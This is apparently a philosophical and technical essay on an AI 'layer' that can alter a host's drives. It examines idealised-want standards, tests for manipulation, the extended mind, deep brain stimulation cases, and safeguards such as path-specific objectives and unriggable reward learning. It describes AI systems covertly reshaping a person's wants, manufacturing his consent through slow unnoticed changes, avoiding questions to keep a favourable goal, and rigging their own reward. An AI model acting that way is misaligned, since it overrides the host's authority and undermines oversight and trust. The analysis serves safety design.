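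But the same reasoning can apply to much more ordinary wants. The lonely man might say that he wants to see friends because he enjoys their company, while the layer finds that he mostly fears being alone and wishes he were braver. Railton's adviser considers what a person would want himself to want, so the drives are open to revision. A human adviser could only recommend that the man learn to enjoy solitude, but a layer with write access could reduce his fear that evening.

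### A cabin and a shared house

The idealised man's approval may depend on how he became idealised. Suppose the layer simulates his reflection, and two experiences matter most. One is a month alone in a cabin, reading and working, and the other is a summer sharing a house with old friends.

He ends up with the same information whether the cabin or the house comes first, but the order affects which he prefers. If the cabin comes first, he finds that he can be happy alone, and the house then seems noisy. If the house comes first, he grows attached to the people in it, and the cabin then feels like exile.

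In an invented example, he starts by rating an evening with friends 5 out of 10. The first experience moves his rating by 4 points. The second moves it by only 2, because he sees that experience in light of the first. If the cabin comes first, his rating falls to 1 and then rises to 3, whereas if the house comes first, it rises to 9 and then falls to 7.

Now let the layer serve the result. The actual man goes out four evenings a week and works on the other three. His idealised self gives an evening of work 5 points in both cases. If the layer damped his need for company, he would work every evening, and if it strengthened the need, he would go out every evening. These are the points for one week:

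| Order of reflection | Need left alone | Need damped | Need strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin, then house | 27 | 35 | 21 |
| House, then cabin | 43 | 35 | 49 |

If changing his need for company in either direction loses the layer 30 points once, damping the need more than makes up that loss in the fourth week when he imagines the cabin holiday first. When he imagines the other holiday first, strengthening the need does so in the sixth week. The layer therefore has a reason to alter the need in both cases, and the order of the two imaginary holidays decides the direction. Whoever sets that order can choose whether the layer makes him need company more or less, without lying to him.

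Real reflection may be more stable than this, and nobody has tested it on an idealised person. But Carlsmith points out that much of how people form their values depends on accidents, such as whom they meet and what they read. He imagines a novel, free of factual and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. It is hard to say whether his ideal self should read it, because he would approve of the choice only after reading it.

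### Cleansing the palate

A natural remedy is to control for order. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) compares idealisation to a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have him clean his palate between flavours and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever comes first. The layer could run both orders and average the results. With the numbers above, the average is 5, which is where the man began.

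A palate also recovers within minutes, whereas a summer with close friends may change someone for good. Sobel himself raised this problem in 1994, in objections that crazy88 and Muehlhauser summarise. If a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one biases him about the next, the fairest test would be to wipe his memory between lives and restore all the memories at the end. But the man who remembers everything would have his own outlook, and he may misjudge lives that felt quite different when he lived them. The process might also drive him mad. Designers could insist on a sane adviser, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the original man would still be sane afterwards.

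Connie Rosati, the philosopher who named ideal adviser theories in 1995, made a related objection. People need particular traits to appreciate particular lives, and no one can have all of those traits at once. An adviser changed enough to appreciate every life might have no more authority over the lonely man than a stranger would.

Sobel also argued that a person's outlook changes over time, so idealising the same person at 30 and at 50 could produce two advisers who disagree. Picking one looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to compare their ratings, which is the same difficulty that arose with Bob's two selves.

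### The layer marks its own work

The layer would probably work out the host's idealised wants itself, since it has the most information about him and the most computing power. It would then act on its own findings and judge how well it had done. If it worked out those wants each morning from the current state of his brain, it could change them by changing his brain, and privileged reward would lose its main advantage over real-time reward.

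The idealised man's own approval doesn't show that the process went well. Carlsmith notes that someone who had brainwashed him into valuing only paperclips could probably also make him see the brainwashing as enlightenment. We could add more checks, but there is no obvious point at which to stop. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and ten more copies check each step, we can still ask why we didn't use a hundred copies.

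The actual man can't check much either. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of light but can't explain why. The ordinary Carlsmith is inclined to choose a world of happy puppies. The enhanced version says this would be a ridiculous mistake, and the ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether his adviser has seen something precious or gone wrong.

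Sobel's last 1994 objection is that such an adviser, having experienced something close to perfection, might conclude that his ordinary self would be better off dead, much as a person might despair at the prospect of severe brain damage. A layer's host is more likely to face a milder version of this judgement, in which an adviser who stopped needing anyone long ago might regard loneliness as a defect to repair.

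An independent way to tell when an idealisation had gone wrong would help. The philosopher David Enoch argued that we clean a watch and check its battery because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch determined the correct time, any reading would be right and we would have no reason to repair it. He argued that people who think a person's wants make things good for him likewise have no good reason to idealise those wants.

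Sobel replies that they do have one. Information gives a person a more accurate idea of what he is choosing, as when someone who has never tasted pineapple discovers he loves it. This seems right, and it gives engineers a rough limit. They can justify telling the idealised man what solitude and friendship are like, but Sobel's argument doesn't obviously justify making him calmer, braver or less needy before he answers, because those changes affect how he judges as well as what he knows.

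### Serving the ideal can move him away from it

Carroll and colleagues show that even if the engineers somehow picked the right θ*, a layer could serve it faithfully and still leave the host's wants further from it. Their example is Derek, a reluctant poet. If the layer uses the ambitious Derek's wants as θ*, it will push him into a life that turns him against poetry.

The same could happen to the lonely man. Say his idealised self gives every evening with friends 7 points, and the layer arranges one every night. After two months he is exhausted and can't stand his friends. The layer still earns 7 points an evening, because only the idealised man's ratings count. A better-designed ideal might include a wish not to grow sick of his friends, but engineers would have to anticipate many such problems or trust the layer to find them.

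### Four ways to limit the damage

Engineers could compute the man's ideal from a record they made of him before he had the layer. The layer could not then improve its score by altering the evidence, which partly answers the worry about a layer that judges itself. They could also have another group do the extrapolation and give the layer only the result. But that group would still have to choose an order for the cabin and the house. The record would also leave out everything he had learned since, so the old ideal might overrule him even if he now had good reason to disagree with it.

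Using the ideal only as a veto does more to limit paternalism. Yudkowsky proposed that it should be much easier for a distant extrapolation to stop something than to start it. If our vastly more advanced selves cared a great deal about cheesecake, that would not be a good reason to make people eat more of it, though it might be a reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. He soon doubted that this rule should be built in from the start, because it might make a bad initial design hard to replace.

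When a layer serves only one host, giving the host's idealised self a veto seems well worth it. The layer would act only on what the host actually asked for, and could refuse if the idealised self would object. It could not push Derek into poetry or cure the lonely man of loneliness just because their idealised selves would want it. It could still refuse Alice her burger, though, and if it refused often enough, it would control much of her life.

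A third way to handle the order of reflection is to consult many idealised selves instead of one. Crazy88 and Muehlhauser suggest a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom, in which versions of the person from different starting times and paths vote and make trades. This avoids wiping memories or choosing a single version, but somebody still has to choose the members. If most possible paths drive people mad, most members of a randomly selected parliament could be mad. Crazy88 and Muehlhauser also admit that the parliament may do little about advisers who look down on ordinary life.

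Carroll and colleagues define a stricter test, *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π passes only if every cognitive state θ that the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(πnoop) for every θ

Here EUθ is the total reward that the person in state θ would expect to give, and πnoop is the policy of doing nothing. We can apply the test to just the two idealised versions of the lonely man, counting his present week as inaction. Over ten weeks, both versions score damping his need for company at 320. The cabin-first man scores leaving it alone at 270 and the house-first man scores it at 430, so the house-first man blocks damping. The cabin-first man blocks strengthening the need, which he scores at 180, so it stays as it is.

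Requiring agreement can be too strict, however. Under the full test, the original Bob can block every policy that exposes him to conspiracy theories, because he rates exposure below inaction, so only inaction passes. That protects Bob, but Diana's scores are identical to his, so her trainer could never nudge her. Restricting the test to idealised selves would help if they mostly agreed. Carlsmith thinks a wide range of them might at least share some judgements, such as that torturing cats would be a mistake. They may disagree much more about how many friends a man needs.

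The last option is to leave the reflection to the host. Carlsmith ends up close to this view. He treats idealised selves as possible advisers, none of whom has final authority, and thinks that a person partly creates his values by choosing whom to listen to. A layer could tell the lonely man what the cabin-first and house-first versions of him would say, and let him decide. This answers the objection that the layer is paternalistic, and lets him judge its work. But the layer would still choose which version he heard from first, and once he had decided, it would again be following his stated wants, with the same opportunities to influence them.

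### Which standard invites more reshaping?

A layer that serves its host's present or stated wants has an incentive to change him if that would make him easier to please. The drives most at risk are those that are hard to satisfy. This kind of change is hard to notice because the host may never complain.

An idealised standard mostly removes that reason, provided the layer isn't allowed to change the ideal and the ideal doesn't itself approve of the bliss machine. But it introduces another reason to change drives, which can apply to any of them. Where food is plentiful, a layer that served its host's present wants would have little reason to tamper with his hunger, because it could easily order dinner. One that served his idealised wants might reduce his appetite anyway, because his idealised self would rather be thin. People who take semaglutide may have made the same judgement, but they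 made it themselves and can stop taking the drug.

Serving stated wants risks more wireheading and more quiet lowering of expectations, while actively pursuing idealised wants risks wider and more deliberate changes towards somebody's idea of a better person. Neither kind of want seems safe as the only target for a layer with write access to the drives. The ideal is probably safest as a veto on what the host asks for, based on an early record and several orders of reflection. The layer would then help the lonely man find friends when he asked, and would need a request from him before altering his need for them.

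## When the AI is part of the mind, what separates self-change from manipulation?

Requiring a layer to wait for a request before it alters a drive protects the host only if the request is really his. The lonely man might ask his layer to weaken his need for company because he has thought about it, or because the layer has spent a month making solitude attractive. He might use the same words and feel equally sure in both cases. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling such cases apart, mostly with hypnotists and brainwashers in mind. An AI layer is a harder case because it may count as part of the person it changes.

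### Four tests and where they fail

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between two levels of desire. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish to lose the craving. Frankfurt thought that only humans seem to form second-order desires, according to Pomona College teaching notes on his 1971 paper. He was most interested in *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of an unwilling drug addict, who wants to act on his wish to stay clean but acts on the craving instead, and so lacks free will. By this test, a changed drive is the host's own if he wants it to be the one that moves him.

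A thorough hypnotist could implant the endorsement along with the desire. If a layer damped the man's need for company and also made him want to need nobody, his desires would agree. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life From Legacy*, uses examples from science fiction to argue that manipulation doesn't undermine accounts of freedom like Frankfurt's. Frankfurt himself accepted that someone who got a whole new character from a manipulator could be responsible for what he did with it. If the changed man forgets his sister's birthday, for example, she can still blame him. That may be right about responsibility, but it doesn't follow that the layer was entitled to change him.

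John Christman added a condition about a desire's history. In the early 1990s he asked whether the person would have resisted the process that produced the desire if he had paid attention to that process. His later work asks whether the person feels alienated from the desire when he reflects on it and its origins. The hypnotist's victim would probably fail this test once he heard about the hypnosis. But a layer could dull the unease that such news would normally cause. The man could then learn exactly what the layer had done, think it over for weeks and feel no alienation. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman also discusses the worry that this kind of test assumes more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

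Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* contains a case meant to show that reflecting on new values afterwards isn't enough to make them autonomous. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher, and her colleague Beth is more relaxed. Their dean hires brainwashers, who copy Ann's values into Beth overnight without telling her. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, examines her new values and approves of them. Mele argues that Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life.

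Direct stimulation would usually bypass those capacities too, so Mele's condition covers much of what a layer with write access could do. The condition works less well for a layer that uses words. Suppose the layer tells the man only true stories about friendships that ended badly. He weighs the stories carefully and decides that friends are not worth the trouble. The layer has selected all the evidence he considered without bypassing his judgement. Mele could reply that autonomy also requires adequate information. That seems right, but it makes bypassing only part of the test for manipulation.

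Many writers define manipulation as hidden influence. That might explain what is wrong with the one-sided stories, since the man doesn't know about the selection. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects that definition and gives the example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. His pressure can be obvious to everyone and still be manipulative. Klenk also points out that, if manipulation had to be hidden, a salesman's trick would stop being manipulation when a buyer saw through it, even though the salesman had behaved in the same way.

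Klenk's own definition concerns how the manipulator chooses a method. Someone acts manipulatively if they aim to make you do, think or feel something, and disregard whether their method reveals to you any reasons you may have for it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now calls this attitude indifference. He used to call it carelessness, but that made people think of lazy manipulators, and many manipulators are cunning.

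The definition suits an AI layer because it doesn't require malice or even conscious thought. Klenk suggests asking whether the designers of a meditation app would have chosen its reminders if the reminders hadn't shown users a reason to be mindful. We can ask the same about a layer. If its makers score it on contentment, it will tend to keep whatever words or pulses raise contentment, whether or not they show the man a reason to change.

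Indifference is too broad a test of wrongdoing, though. Parents of young children and salespeople often choose whatever method works. A smoker who asks his layer to numb a craving gets a pulse of current that reveals no reason to him. Klenk accepts that such cases count as manipulation because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. His definition therefore identifies influence that needs further justification, which the smoker's own request could provide.

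The four tests lead to different conclusions about Mr B's passion for Johnny Cash. It passes Frankfurt's test because he was delighted with it, and Christman's because he would probably not have felt alienated from it on reflection. It fails Mele's because the current bypassed his judgement. By Klenk's definition nobody manipulated him, because nobody was trying to change his taste. A host's wants could likewise change without his control even if neither the layer nor its makers aimed to change them.

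### Can one part of a mind manipulate another?

Unlike the hypnotist, the dean and the worried father, an AI layer might not be separate from the person it influences. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argued that a person's mind can include things outside the skull. In their main example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory, because the notebook entry guides his actions the way her memory guides hers.

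They list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether belief requires past endorsement, since people may be able to acquire beliefs without it, for example through subliminal perception. A layer could have the other three features more fully than any notebook. Clark and Chalmers also imagine people plugging an extra short-term memory module into their brains, and consider its processes as cognitive as if they had always been there.

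This suggests an argument that a layer can't manipulate its host:

1. Manipulation requires two parties, a manipulator and somebody else.
2. A device that the host constantly uses, easily reaches and automatically trusts is part of his mind.
3. The layer is such a device.
4. So when the layer alters one of his drives, he is altering himself, and there is no manipulator.

*AI as IA* (2025) discusses a similar argument about authenticity. Theodore relies on an AI adviser for moral guidance. One might say that if the adviser is an extension of his mind, he reasons authentically whenever it does. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, also treat AI as a working part of a person's cognition. They want the person and the AI to keep the system safe by regulating each other, with less reliance on outside control. But they warn of *cognitive surrender*, in which people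 hand over their judgement without reflection.

The argument that the layer can't be a manipulator fails on Clark and Chalmers's own view, which allows one person to be part of another's mind. They mention John Wooden, a basketball coach who rarely remembered names. His wife Nell had an excellent memory for them and recognised people for him at tournaments. On their view, some of his beliefs could have been in her head. She could also have lied to him about who somebody was. So a part of your mind can also be a separate agent that can manipulate you.

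The host might have reason to reject a change even if no second agent caused it. A man who drinks too much can persuade himself that he has it under control, and he would be unwise to trust that belief even though nobody else misled him. If the AI layer is part of the host, some of the changes it makes could resemble this kind of self-deception, and their coming from within would hardly show that the host endorses them.

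People also deliberately work against parts of themselves. A woman might put her alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom so that she has to get up to turn it off. The trick seems harmless because it serves her own plan, which she could explain to anyone. An AI layer might similarly trick its host out of smoking to help him carry out his own plan to quit. But if the layer tried to raise a score he had never agreed to, predicted his objections and waited until he was tired, the plan would not be his just because the layer was in his brain.

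The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in Clark and Chalmers's paper: that processing outside the brain can belong to a person's mind, and that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. The distinction is useful here because a layer's calculations could be part of the host's thinking even if its objective was not one of his desires.

The case against the argument is stronger when another party controls the layer's updates. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a notebook entry that someone had tampered with, but leave the question open. Suppose a prankster changes 53rd Street to 51st, and Otto walks to the wrong place. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the prankster has altered his mind, which seems worse than misleading him. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter as much morally as interfering with the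 person.

A company that can retrain a layer overnight is an outsider, like the prankster, and its interference becomes more serious the more fully the layer belongs to the host's mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that when an AI system works as part of someone's thinking, constraining it is more than a change to a tool, so anyone who disrupts it needs a justification proportionate to what the user loses. The company might therefore wrong the host by adding an influence or by removing an ability he had come to rely on in his thinking. Owning the layer outright would protect him from both, but not from the aims it came with.

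Joining the layer to the mind makes manipulation harder to detect. Automatic trust helps make a device part of someone's mind, but it would also help a manipulator. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that AI can shape what people attend to before they consciously deliberate, where ordinary oversight can't reach. People normally judge an idea partly by remembering where it came from, which psychologists call *source monitoring*. In a science-fiction novel that Clark and Chalmers quote, information from a computer keeps popping into a man's head after he disconnects, and he wonders "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?"

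*Doom Researching* (2026) reports that Clark has since recommended *extended cognitive hygiene*, habits of checking whether outside aids are improving or degrading a person's own thinking. Zhang could practise it only if he knew which thoughts to check.

### Four changes to one man

A host who smokes decides to quit. He asks his layer to reduce the craving, and it explains what it will do and what might go wrong. The stimulation stops whenever he tells it to.

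In another case, the layer detects that he is lonely and reduces his need for company without telling him. Three months later he finds out and says he is glad.

Or the layer could get his permission by first making him more likely to give it. For a month, it slightly reduces the pleasure he takes in evenings out and keeps bringing up people who live happily alone. He then asks it to reduce his need for company, and it does.

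The last possibility is a series of changes too small to notice. The layer weakens his need by 0.2 per cent a day, or about 1.4 per cent a week. After a year, the need has about 48 per cent of its original strength (0.998³⁶⁵).

We can score these cases by whether he consented beforehand, whether he endorses the change afterwards, whether the layer was open about what it was doing and why, and whether he can reverse it. We can also check the change against something the layer hasn't influenced, such as the opinion of a friend who knows him well and has no layer, or a record of his wishes from before he got his.

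| What happens | Prior consent | Later endorsement | Openness about reasons | Reversibility | Approval by an uninfluenced judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He asks the layer to damp his craving for cigarettes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The layer damps his need for company, and he approves later | No | Yes | No | Yes, but he may never want to | Probably not |
| The layer makes him want the change first | Yes, but the layer produced it | Yes | No | Yes, but he may never want to | Probably not |
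| Small changes add up unnoticed | No | Yes, if anyone asks him | No | Perhaps only partly | Probably not |

He endorses the result in all four cases, so we can't use his endorsement to tell them apart. An objection from him would still be useful evidence, because a man who complains about a change despite its effects on him has probably noticed something wrong. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) makes a similar point about people who have gradually handed their judgement to an AI system and are entirely satisfied. It recommends looking at how they came to decide: whether they had real alternatives, whether their reasons were their own and whether they could have disagreed.

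A test of prior consent would also allow the layer that spent a month preparing him to agree, unless we ask how it obtained his consent. A stricter rule would require him to have agreed to the preparation too. Few people would agree to a month of duller evenings meant to make them consent to something else.

Consent to each step doesn't protect him from the slow change either. The layer could ask every morning whether it may weaken his need for other people by 0.2 per cent, and give an honest reason each time. He might agree 365 times without agreeing to lose half of that need. The layer must therefore disclose the total change and get his consent to it. Comparing him with a record from a year earlier would reveal a change too gradual to notice from week to week.

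The uninfluenced judge gives the right answer in every row, but a real judge would be less reliable. The man's friend might disapprove because she misses him, and an old record may be out of date, so disapproval is a better reason to look closer than to reach a verdict. The table is also easy to fill in because each description states what the layer did. A real host would have only his own feelings and whatever the layer told him.

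### Asking the patient twice

Doctors have already had to decide which mental state a patient should be in when they ask him about treatment. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had been receiving deep brain stimulation for three years. The stimulation let him move reasonably well but made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts. At lower settings his insight returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. No intermediate setting gave him both mobility and insight.

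He had to choose between living in a nursing home with the stimulation off and a clear mind, and living in a psychiatric ward with the stimulation on and a working body. The doctors asked him while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent then. He chose the stimulation, and they had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

His choice resembles the smoker's request more than the other three cases do. He consented while the current wasn't affecting his judgement, and he knew what it did to him. His case also shows that someone can have good reason to accept a change that damages his judgement. But he was severely disabled when he decided, so the unstimulated state was not neutral. And once the current was on, he would no longer be competent to reconsider, so other people had to watch over his interests.

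People who take medication can always cut down or stop, but people with stimulators largely depend on a doctor to change the settings (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*). A host might similarly depend on a company, or on the layer itself, to change the layer's settings.

Stimulation can also change what a patient chooses without making her incompetent. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, invent a patient, Ruth, whose stimulator eases her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. She also has bowel cancer. With the device on, she can't face a demanding operation that might remove the cancer. With it off, she feels able to go through with it. She understands the options equally well both times. Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors offer to ask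 such patients twice, once in each state, and they describe five ways to proceed if the answers differ. Applied to the lonely man, these would work as follows:

- Doctors could follow the answer from the patient's usual state. This favours the man with his layer on, because he hardly ever turns it off.
- They could follow the latest answer, which gives the layer the most time to influence him.
- They could follow the earliest answer, which protects him from later influence but ignores what he has learned since.
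- They could write down his reasons in each state and show them to him in the other. The man without his layer could then read why he had wanted to need nobody.
- They could look for an option that he chooses in both states, such as dinner with one friend a week.

Meier and D'Sa don't call any of these the best, though they expect the exchange of reasons to give the most detailed picture. It is limited because the patient is always either on or off stimulation, so he has no neutral standpoint from which to compare the two sets of reasons. People often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own thinking, because both fit into a story that makes sense to them. Someone who knows the patient well might notice a break in that story, but relatives bring in influences of their own.

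Switching off a device also does not make the patient who he would have been without it. He remembers what happened while it was on, and long use may cause lasting changes in the brain. Still, asking him both with the device on and with it off would expose some kinds of manipulation. If his need for company returned within hours of switching off, and he was then horrified that he had lost it, his contentment the day before would count for much less.

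Patients can also say whether they still feel like themselves. In a 2006 study, Michael Schüpbach's team interviewed people with Parkinson's disease after surgery, and some described feeling estranged from themselves. Leentjens and colleagues argue that a change in how someone understands himself isn't wrong in itself, since divorce and bereavement cause such changes too. They think it matters ethically whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. Stimulation might be liberating for someone whose life has revolved around compulsions, although they say little is known about this.

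Asking a patient whether a change feels liberating or estranging makes sense when the doctor has no interest in a particular answer. An AI layer scored on its host's contentment would score higher if he found every change liberating. Reports of estrangement are therefore worth taking seriously, but a host who feels entirely himself may have changed too smoothly to notice.

### Binding a later self

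The man with Parkinson's disease made a decision that his manic self would have to live with. Ulysses makes a similar decision in Homer's *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship is past. A *Ulysses contract* is an advance instruction to override one's own later wishes. Someone with bipolar disorder might use one to authorise treatment that he expects to refuse during his next manic episode.

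The lonely man could tell his layer never to change his need for company, even if he later begs it to. If the layer obeyed, it would gain nothing by spending a month persuading him to ask. But the same instruction would also bind him if he changed his mind for good reasons. Alice faced this problem when she reversed her instruction and asked for a burger. Under the law in England and Wales, her later request would prevail if the matter were medical. Meier and D'Sa explain that an earlier decision can't bind a patient who is still competent, so giving it priority would require a new legal mechanism.

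Ulysses also had an easier problem, because he knew what would corrupt his judgement and that the influence would end when the ship had passed. A host who lives with his layer may know neither. He could get some of the same protection from a weaker contract that requires him to wait three months and make his request again with the layer off. He would have to follow that procedure, but the decision would still be his.

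In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul raises a doubt about consenting in advance at all. She discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Suppose you could become a vampire. Everyone who has done it recommends it, but they are all vampires now, and you can't know what it would be like for you. Having a first child is a more ordinary example. Paul argues that you can't make such a choice in the usual way, by comparing how good each life would be for you, but that you can still choose based on whether you want to discover the new life and who you would become.

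How far this undermines consent depends on the drive. The smoker probably remembers life before cigarettes, so he has some idea of what he is asking for. A man who has always needed company has no memory of life without that need. He could learn something from a trial that ended automatically after a week, though perhaps not what ten years without wanting friends would be like. The Parkinson's patient had already lived with and without the mania, so he knew far more about both options than most people do before a transformative change.

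### Being able to turn back

Nora Ammann, who has written about how AI could change human values, judges a change in values by the process that produced it. She thinks people's values legitimately change all the time, but a change is suspect if it undermines the person's ability to notice where it is leading and correct it. This explains well what is wrong with weakening the man's need by 0.2 per cent a day. If he had known about it, he might have welcomed the first month's change and stopped there.

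Christman would not require autonomous people to be able to undo a change in themselves. According to a review of his 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, some people have commitments that define them so completely that it would be unrealistic to require the ability to reject those commitments. A mother who couldn't stop loving her children if she tried has not lost control of her life. So a change can be permanent and still be the host's own. Reversibility is better treated as a safeguard in case the host is wrong about where the change came from.

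*Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a study from the MIT Media Lab, gives a further reason to want such insurance. The researchers couldn't ethically test an AI layer on people, so they used a language model as a stand-in for the human mind. A second system, the AI-Symbiont, read and altered the model's internal activity. Steering that suited the task improved the model's performance, and badly aligned steering worsened it by a larger amount. But a language model isn't a brain, and the study measured only task performance, so the same imbalance may not hold for drives.

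### Which tests survive

Some tests, including Frankfurt's and the later version of Christman's, ask only what the host thinks now. They can't prove that a change was his own, because the AI layer could also have produced his opinion of the change. They are still useful when he objects to it.

Prior consent can still separate self-change from manipulation, but the host must have agreed to the whole change, and the layer must not have produced the agreement. Openness about reasons can also separate them if it means more than disclosure. The layer should give the host the considerations on both sides and drop the idea if they don't convince him. A layer that wasn't indifferent in Klenk's sense would do roughly that. Mele's condition then applies mainly to changes that nobody requested.

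Suppose the lonely man takes a job at an Antarctic research station for the winter. He has done it before and remembers how badly he missed his friends. Before he leaves, he asks the layer, without prompting, to reduce his need for company until spring. The change would pass every test, even though the layer would be weakening the same drive as in the suspicious cases. The tests protect his authority over the drive, which includes the authority to weaken it.

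The hardest requirement to meet is an uninfluenced judge. His friends will hear about the change mostly from him, after it has affected him. They may not be independent either if they have layers from the same company.

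## Can a layer be built that leaves the drives alone?

A friend who notices that the lonely man has changed can only say so afterwards. Engineers would prefer to prevent the change. They could try to give the layer no reason to alter his drives, limit how much it may change them, deny it the tools to do so, or add something that warns him.

A good safeguard would also have to allow some changes. The smoker who asks his layer to reduce his craving wants it to alter a drive, and a design that protects the lonely man by refusing the smoker has a real drawback.

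### Giving no credit for a changed drive

In the company example, the layer could raise its score by finding friends for the man or by making him easier to please. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training a system so that it gets no reward from the second method.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state we would want it to be in and deliberate interference could easily do harm. People's preferences are a typical case. The paper uses a diagram with arrows from the system's action to everything it affects, and from there to the reward. If a path runs from the action through a person's need for company to the reward, the system has an incentive to control that need. A *path-specific objective* removes that path from the calculation. An ordinary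 agent picks the action a that maximises U(a, Z(a)), where U is the total reward and Z(a) is the state of the person's drives after that action. The path-specific agent maximises U(a, Z(ā)), where ā is some default action. It scores each action as if the person's drives had developed as they would under the default.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them to get the 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its points as though the person would stay there whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person happens to fall in anyway, the agent takes the short route.

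For the lonely man, the rule scores damping as though he still had his original need. Over 30 days, damping totals −60 points and meeting the need totals 150. Initial reward gives the same totals, but under this rule the layer doesn't have to hold him to his first preferences forever. If his need fades for some reason other than damping, the layer can adjust to the change.

The main objection is that a system can change people even when it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific versions slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused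 some drift.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. Drives that an electrode can reach look much less stable. A path-specific objective would not have prevented Mr B's passion for Johnny Cash, because nobody was aiming to produce it.

The method also fails the smoker, at least in its simple form. The layer can help him only by changing his craving, and it isn't rewarded for that if the engineers have marked cravings as delicate. They could lift the protection whenever a host asks, but the layer would then have an incentive to get him to ask. A better arrangement might treat the request as delicate too, so that the layer is rewarded for carrying it out only if he would have made it anyway.

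### A standard that the layer can't rig

Path-specific objectives require engineers to already have a reward. A layer that instead learns what its host wants while serving him could influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and will adopt whichever answer comes first, so the child asks the mother. Asking her would still be the better choice if it lost a point whichever career she named, because 9 is more than 1.

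Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the learner's actions can shift, on average, which goal it ends up with. A learner can still manipulate its goal when the process is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is to win with that side. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals, so that it will be trying to lose. Each goal still has a one-half chance, so the process is unriggable, but the program will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The stronger requirement is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner can't affect.

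The group also trained simple agents on a version of the career problem. In one case, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but until the agent asked, it counted each career, doctor and banker, as half its goal. It never asked and went straight for the banker's money, earning 4.9 points by its own count but −0.1 by the parents' standard. A layer that expected its host to say "leave my need for company alone" might likewise avoid asking.

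The proposed repair uses a counterfactual, a fact about what would have happened. If an agent must maximise the reward that somebody will write on a note in an hour, it can write the note itself. If it must instead maximise the reward that somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing the note. The lonely man's layer would likewise serve the wishes he would have expressed without it.

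This stops a layer from spending a month making its host want to be changed, but the host also loses much of his power to correct the layer. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so the engineers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking. That is awkward in the smoker's case. Without a layer, he would never have asked one to numb his craving, but he might have asked a doctor for nicotine patches, and somebody has to decide beforehand whether those are the same wish.

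### Keeping the layer unsure

A third approach is to build a machine that starts out uncertain about the goals of the person it acts for. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) explains this setup, called an *assistance game*. The person and the machine get the same reward, but only the person knows what determines it. The machine therefore has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction. If the host shouts "stop" while the layer is ordering dinner, the layer learns that it has probably misjudged him.

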